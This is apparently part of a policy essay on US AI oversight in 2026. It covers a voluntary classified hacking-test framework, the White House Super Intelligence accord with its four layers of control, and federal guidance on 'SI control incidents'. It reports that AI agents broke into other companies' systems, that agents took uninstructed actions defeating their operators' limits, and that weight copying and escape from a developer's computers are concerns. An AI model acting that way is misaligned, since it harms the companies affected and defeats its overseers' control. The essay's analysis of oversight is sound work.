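The agencies finished the framework in early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Those break-ins cannot have prompted the order, which was signed in June. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September. Keeping the tests secret is reasonable because models learn to do well on tests that circulate widely, as Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop, but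 there seems to be less reason to keep the procedure secret.

### The two orders compared

| | Reporting duty of 2023 | Testing order of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute, at a published number | Result on classified hacking tests |
| Starting point | When a company plans to train | When a company chooses to ask |
| Legal power | Defense Production Act | No particular statute named |
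| Obligation | Report plans, security and test results | None |
| What officials receive | The company's own account | The model itself |
| Penalty for refusing | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison | None |
| Dangers named | Weapons, cyberattack, evasion of human control | Cyberattack |

The newer order is better in two respects. It judges a model by what it can do, which avoids the main weakness of the compute threshold, that it could miss a small model that is good at hacking. Officials who have the model can also look for dangers that its developer never thought to test, whereas in 2023 a company that ran no tests had no results to report.

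A company could calculate for itself whether it had crossed the earlier threshold of 10^26 operations, but it cannot know whether it has crossed a classified one without asking. The government may not learn of a model whose developer doesn't ask. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to the same gap, and to the risk that 30 days would be too short or the criteria too narrow. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract hackers.

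Its analysts also saw a shift from "safety", such as encoding human values in AI, to "security", meaning protection from outside threats. This overstates the difference, because Biden had also justified his reporting requirement on national security grounds. But his example of a model that evades human control by deception disappeared. Hacking tests are still indirectly relevant to that danger, because a model would probably need hacking skills to escape the computers its developer keeps it on.

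Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, any system those agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement applies only to the government's own tools.

Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) said the voluntary framework "could provide a foundation for more substantial federal oversight" and advised developers to consider leaving room for the 30 days in their release schedules. Voluntary schemes often become mandatory this way, because a company that has planned for a review has less reason to fight a law that requires one.

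### Pressure outside the framework

The administration did not rely only on voluntary cooperation. A July 2026 Congressional Research Service paper mentions, in a single clause, officials "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber abilities, but does not give the date or legal basis. This went further than anything Biden did to an AI developer, because his reporting duty included no power to keep a model from users. It also seems inconsistent with Trump's rejection of mandatory approval. Companies may reasonably wonder how voluntary the tests are if the government can have a model withdrawn.

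The Defense Department reportedly threatened in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act against an AI developer. Neither the June order nor the Congressional Research Service's paper mentions such a threat, and it is best treated as unconfirmed. Biden used the Act's information power to learn what dangerous abilities companies had found. A department that wanted a model for its own operations would instead use the Act to obtain it, through the power to put defense orders ahead of a company's other customers.

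### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amodei and Musk had each signed one of the 2023 warnings. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, although both companies had made the 2023 pledges.

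The one-page text asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems

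Companies must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This almost certainly reflects the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems.

The accord improves on the 2023 pledges in some ways. It covers models during training, while the earlier red-teaming promise applied only to public releases, and it gives outside auditors a regular role, as the pause letter's signatories had wanted. But each company hires its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text prescribes no common method. The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and its signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps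 into laws or regulations".

On the same day, Trump ordered the government to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law permits. In 2023 the word was associated with people who feared the technology, as in the title of the Bostrom book that the pause letter cited. Trump used it as praise, and The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's poor public image.

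### October to December 2026

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It is meant to coordinate federal work so that the United States keeps its lead, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* from iDNES.cz. Trump does not share the fear that AI could escape control and destroy humanity, according to the same report, and he insists that its development cannot be slowed.

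Meanwhile, his agencies were writing about something very close to that fear. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the central term, an "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that defeat the limits their operator has set. The term excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent into it. The agencies separated systems that go wrong by themselves from systems that somebody misuses, which Harris had not done in London.

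The practices advised companies to build their controls on the expectation that agents would often find and exploit weaknesses, and named the copying of model weights as a particular concern. They also called for companies to assess the risks before a training run, and to begin or resume it only when their leaders were satisfied. This describes loss of control in far more detail than the clause in Biden's definition. But the practices are voluntary, and their examples are break-ins, unauthorized payments and misused machinery.

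The testing center was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that its staff were answering informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. This arrangement may make it harder for the center to publish results that embarrass the White House or a company the president favors.

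On 3 December officials met the accord's signatories to set deadlines. The companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Also by 31 January, each company "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review its compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

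No federal rule requiring AI developers to test or report on their most capable models appears to have taken effect by early December 2026. The chip rule of November is binding, but it covers foreign customers' access to hardware. Trump also said that month that the Securities and Exchange Commission would require companies to use the term "super intelligence". That requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking and might violate the right to free speech. In Congress, one bill would require certain models to be evaluated before release, and a draft of a broader law covers security testing, but neither had passed when the Congressional Research Service described them in July.

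### Party or persuasion?

In December 2023, before Commerce had sent any company its first survey, Trump promised to revoke the order. The timing suggests that the revocation had little to do with how the order worked. The order was also on a longer list of Biden's actions that Trump promised to undo, and a new president can quickly cancel an order without refuting the reasons for it. Aaron Cooper of BSA, which lobbies for software companies, told Fortune in 2024 that the two administrations' approaches had "a lot of similarity".

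Trump kept some earlier measures, including the national emergency over foreign hackers. If he or his advisers had thought the most capable models were dangerous in the same way, they could have kept the reporting duty under a new name, as they later did with the AI Safety Institute. Instead they dropped it and put nothing in its place for sixteen months. The change of party explains the quick revocation of the order but not the length of this gap.

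Evidence of hacking seems to have moved the administration to act. It addressed software attacks in June, and by the autumn, after AI agents had broken into real companies, it was asking developers to guard against models that act without instructions. The researchers who signed the 2023 statements had wanted governments to act before such incidents happened.
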